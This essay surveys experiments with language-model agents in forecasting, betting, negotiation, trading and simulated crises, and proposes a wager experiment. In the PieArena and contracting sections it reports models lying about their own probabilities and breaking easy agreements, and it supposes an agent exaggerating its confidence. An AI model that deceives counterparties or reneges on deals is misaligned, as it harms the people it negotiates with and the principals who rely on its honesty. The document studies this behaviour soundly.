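Researchers have started to test AI systems as forecasters, negotiators, traders and wartime leaders. Nearly all recent experiments use language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and many of those models are now a generation or more out of date. A bet can help two such models only if they still disagree about something after seeing each other's estimates.

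### How far language models disagree

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same background text and asked them for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters, and Spiro describes the three as a single forecaster with noise.

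That sounds as if they would have little to bet on, but forecasters with similar errors can still disagree a lot. If one model gives an event an 80% chance, another gives it 30%, and it doesn't happen, both have erred in the same direction. Subtracting one error from the other cancels the result and leaves the gap between the forecasts. The average squared gap is therefore

variance of error 1 + variance of error 2 − 2 × covariance + (difference between the average errors)².

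Spiro reports enough about each model's accuracy and bias to work this out.

| Models | Correlation of errors | Typical gap between forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude | 0.82 | 25 points |
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 0.75 | 29 points |
| Claude and Gemini | 0.74 | 29 points |

The last column is a root-mean-square average, which gives large gaps extra weight. A wager on a proxy event could replace A and B's fight only if they disagreed about the event by at least 30 percentage points. These models probably disagreed by that much on some of the questions.

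It is less clear that the models had different priors. They read the same text but had learned from different training data, and one model may have seen how an event turned out when another had not. Fey and Ramsay asked what a difference in priors could consist of if education counts as information, and the same question applies to training.

Better models may also disagree less. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models make more similar errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents started with $100 each and bet on 50 questions. An agent bet only when its confidence in an answer was higher than the market price. On many questions,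 all ten were right or all ten were wrong.

Models can also learn from each other's estimates. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), models received each other's forecasts once and could then revise their own. This improved accuracy by about 4% in groups of different models, but not in groups of three copies of the same model. Two different models should therefore disagree less if they compare estimates before betting, though we can't tell from the accuracy gain how much disagreement would remain.

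An AI that bets also needs consistent probabilities. Suppose a model gives a drought a 50% chance, a famine a 50% chance if there is a drought, and both together a 40% chance. The first two figures imply a 25% chance of both. An opponent could bet with the model at those two figures to build a claim that costs $25 and pays $100 if both happen, then sell the model the same claim for $40. The opponent would make $15 whatever happened. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) measures how inconsistent a model's forecasts are by the profit an opponent could guarantee in this way.

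Language models can learn how much to stake. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, had models submit a forecast and a wager. A model that stakes w and expects to beat the others' score by m expects a payoff of

wm − cw²,

where c is a constant that the organiser chooses. Its best stake is m ÷ 2c, so a model that expects twice the advantage should bet twice as much. The researchers tested copies of one model with different private documents, different models with the same information, and different models with private documents. Weighting the forecasts by the wagers worked about as well as methods that combine forecasts centrally.

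The second group comes closest to A and B, but the betting was meant to produce a good joint forecast, and the organiser may have to cover a limited loss. A and B have no organiser, so each has to get its winnings from the other.

Some agents may not want to bet. In *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026), ten GPT-5.2 agents received private evidence and could trade on it. In pilot runs, agents told to avoid risk mostly stayed out of the market, and the researchers dropped them from the experiment.

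### Haggling and trading

Language models usually reach a deal when one is available, but they can be slow. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), agents with private information bargained over supply contracts and agreed 98.9% of the time. They took almost three rounds on average, while ideally rational bargainers would have taken 1.25. After losses from delay, the agents kept 66% of the possible gains, while the rational bargainers would have kept 96%.

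Different priors can't explain delays or failures in most of these experiments, because the designs rule out such priors. *Who Should Know What?* (2026), for example, tells both the buyer and the seller that the seller's cost and the buyer's value are each equally likely to be anything from 20 to 100. It then varies how much they learn about each other's figure.

In the largest experiment, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025, *Advancing AI Negotiations*) had 253 people compete by writing prompts for agents that all used GPT-4o-mini. The agents held more than 120,000 negotiations over a chair, a lease or a job. Friendly agents reached more deals but got less from each one, while dominant agents got more from the deals they reached. The agents had different goals and styles, but nobody gave them different beliefs about an uncertain event.

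Stronger models sometimes gain at the expense of weaker ones. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models traded personal belongings for 69 of the company's employees, who had different tastes and private price limits. In the run that counted, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two other runs, the company randomly assigned each person Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. People rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair, so those with the weaker model didn't seem to notice their disadvantage.

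Evidence on whether larger models negotiate better is mixed. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that larger models got better prices as both buyers and sellers, and that the choice of seller model mattered more than the choice of buyer model. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found a similar pattern within Google's Gemini series but not across models generally. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) presents a simulated market from Microsoft in which agents act for customers and businesses. Researchers can use it to study such differences from the first search to the final payment.

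Understanding the other side isn't enough to bargain well. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told some agents what their opponents wanted. The agents understood this accurately but often used it to make concessions without getting much in return, and opening offers strongly influenced the final terms. These agents differed in preferences and information, but if A's and B's agents behaved the same way, the terms of their wager might depend more on who made the first offer than on A's and B's probabilities.

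Trade between AI systems is also weak evidence that they disagree. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) describes simulated asset markets that ran for 20 rounds, in which prices rose above the asset's underlying value and then fell. This happened both when different models traded and when all the traders used the same model, whereas the overpricing that Harrison and Kreps described came from investors' different priors. In the theoretical paper *Will AI Trade?* (2025), Li and Deng argue that agents with common beliefs may keep trading because limits on their computing power prevent them from settling on stable strategies.

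Private information can also lead agents to trade. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) describes about 3,500 experimental prediction markets in which traders received different evidence and could learn from price movements.

### The closest experiment to a wager

One experiment did give the two sides different beliefs and let them use a contingent contract. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, adapted scenarios from business school courses. In one, an inventor licenses an invention to a firm that will seek regulatory approval. Each side has a private estimate of the chance of approval, and the inventor's is much higher. They can agree on an upfront payment and a bonus that the firm pays only if the regulator approves the invention. As with an earn-out, the inventor expects to receive more from the bonus than the firm expects to pay.

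Thirteen models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, played each role against each of the others six times, for a total of 936 negotiations. The researchers repeated these negotiations with software that helped the models track offers and plan. Without the software, GPT-5 ranked first at haggling over a single price but eighth in the licensing scenario, where it rose to second with the software. Skill at haggling over a price may therefore not be enough to negotiate a good bet.

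The results show how successfully each model claimed gains, but not how large a bonus the two sides chose or whether they would have agreed without one. If the two sides failed to agree, each received a fixed amount instead of facing a fight.

The models also lied. Another model counted the false claims in the transcripts, including those about a negotiator's own probabilities. Across the licensing scenario and a job negotiation, the rate ranged from 3 lies per 100 messages for Grok 3 Mini to 48 for Gemini 3 Pro. Telling one more lie per message than the opponent was associated with getting about three percentage points more of the gains. An agent for A might similarly exaggerate its confidence to get a larger side payment.

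Some models also agree when they shouldn't. Zhu and colleagues screened 232 models with a property sale in which no deal could satisfy both sides, and ran it six times with each model. Only 149 walked away every time. This makes the agreement rate an unreliable measure of success. If B's agent accepted an even split, it would avoid a fight, but B would get 10 points less than it expects from fighting.

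### Contracts and programs

Many experiments with contracts use payments to change what agents want to do. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) studied agents that learn by trial and error and can sign binding agreements to pay each other depending on what happens. They proved that if the agents can observe everything and have enough contracts to choose from, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the best joint result. The contracts also helped in their experiments. The agents had conflicting goals but did not disagree about the facts.

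Language models benefit from contracts too. *CoopEval* (2026) tested them in four games in which each player gains by not cooperating. Recent models consistently failed to cooperate when they played once. The most effective ways to produce cooperation were contracts with payments and a mediator that could act for the players. Repeating the game worked much less well when the players' partners kept changing. These agents also differed only in their interests. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) has models write their own contracts, in ordinary or formal language, partly because models cooperate poorly when their positions are unequal.

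Contracts are harder to write when the future is uncertain. Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, had language models negotiate a catering contract and then carry it out over several simulated weeks. The supplier had private information about prices, spoilage and delivery losses. In one very uncertain setting, only three of nine pairings of models agreed on contracts that benefited both sides. The models generally didn't add clauses for contingencies unless prompted, so A and B's agents might never propose a bet on the harvest.

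They might not honour one either. Models broke their agreements with cooperative partners in 16% to 90% of runs, even when the contracts were easy to keep. Instructions or penalties against cheating reduced this to between 3% and 13%, though the models then earned less. The models stood to gain only extra profit on a catering order, much less than the 59 that A would gain by fighting after a bad harvest.

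Letting agents read each other's programs makes promises easier to check, but it doesn't guarantee cooperation. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write programs that could examine each other before acting. Some programs cooperated, some pursued the highest payoff, and some were deceptive. The players differed in their strategies rather than in their priors about an outside event.

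### Simulated crises

Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) puts leading models in simulated nuclear crises. It follows a study by Payne and Alloui-Cros of nearly 32,000 decisions in tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In those tournaments, Google's models exploited cooperative opponents, OpenAI's cooperated even when this badly hurt their results, and Anthropic's adapted to the opponent. Payne found similar "personalities" in the nuclear crises, although the models were newer.

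These personalities differ in strategy, which makes it harder to tell why two models fight. A ruthless model might attack without much confidence of winning, and a very cooperative one might back down even though it expects to win. Studies of optimism therefore have to hold the model's personality fixed.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) brings such experiments closer to Fearon's theory by examining how models respond to the conditions that theorists of war emphasise, and what they write in their private reasoning. It doesn't assume that language models behave like governments, and that assumption isn't needed to study AI negotiators, since the models' own behaviour is the subject.

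### How to test a wager

None of these experiments combines different priors, a wager and a fight. An experiment based on the dispute between A and B could include all three. Two copies of the same model would negotiate over 100 points, so that they would not differ in character or skill. The experimenter would tell both copies the costs of fighting and each other's estimates from that dispute (80% and 70% for their own chances of winning, 80% and 30% for a good harvest). The experimenter would also tell them that they had already shared all their evidence, and would score each by its own probabilities to give it a reason to act on them.

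| What the agents can agree to | What they should do |
|---|---|
| A fixed division | Fight |
| A fixed division or an enforced bet on the harvest | Bet, with more than 60 points at stake |
| The same bet, but the loser can fight instead of paying | Fight |
| A fixed division or an enforced bet on a fair coin | Fight |
| A fixed division, when each gives itself a 55% chance of winning | Settle, with A getting 45 to 55 |

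The coin bet is a control for the harvest bet. If both reduced fighting equally, the agents would be responding to the idea of a bet rather than to their disagreement about the harvest. The last row would show whether the agents can find a settlement when one exists.

The experimenter should compare every agreement with what the two sides expect from fighting. With the original estimates, any fixed division gives them 30 points less in total than they expect from fighting. If the models settle anyway, there are no fights for the harvest bet to prevent. If fighting fell from 80% of negotiations to 60% when the bet became available, about 80 negotiations under each set of rules would usually be enough to detect the change.

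A model may also play the part of A without believing A's probabilities, so a second experiment could use real disagreements between two different models. Each would estimate the chances of many events, read the other's estimates and reasons, and estimate again. The experimenter would keep the events on which they still differed by more than 30 percentage points. The fight could be a match between two game-playing programs, and each side would lose 10 points if it took place. Each model would also have to remain optimistic about its own program, and few pairs might still disagree about both the events and the match.

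A last variation would give B the private crop report from the earlier example and tell A that B has it. A should then turn down the bet priced at 55%, because B's willingness to make it is evidence of a poor harvest. An agent that accepted the bet would be treating B's private information as only a difference in priors.
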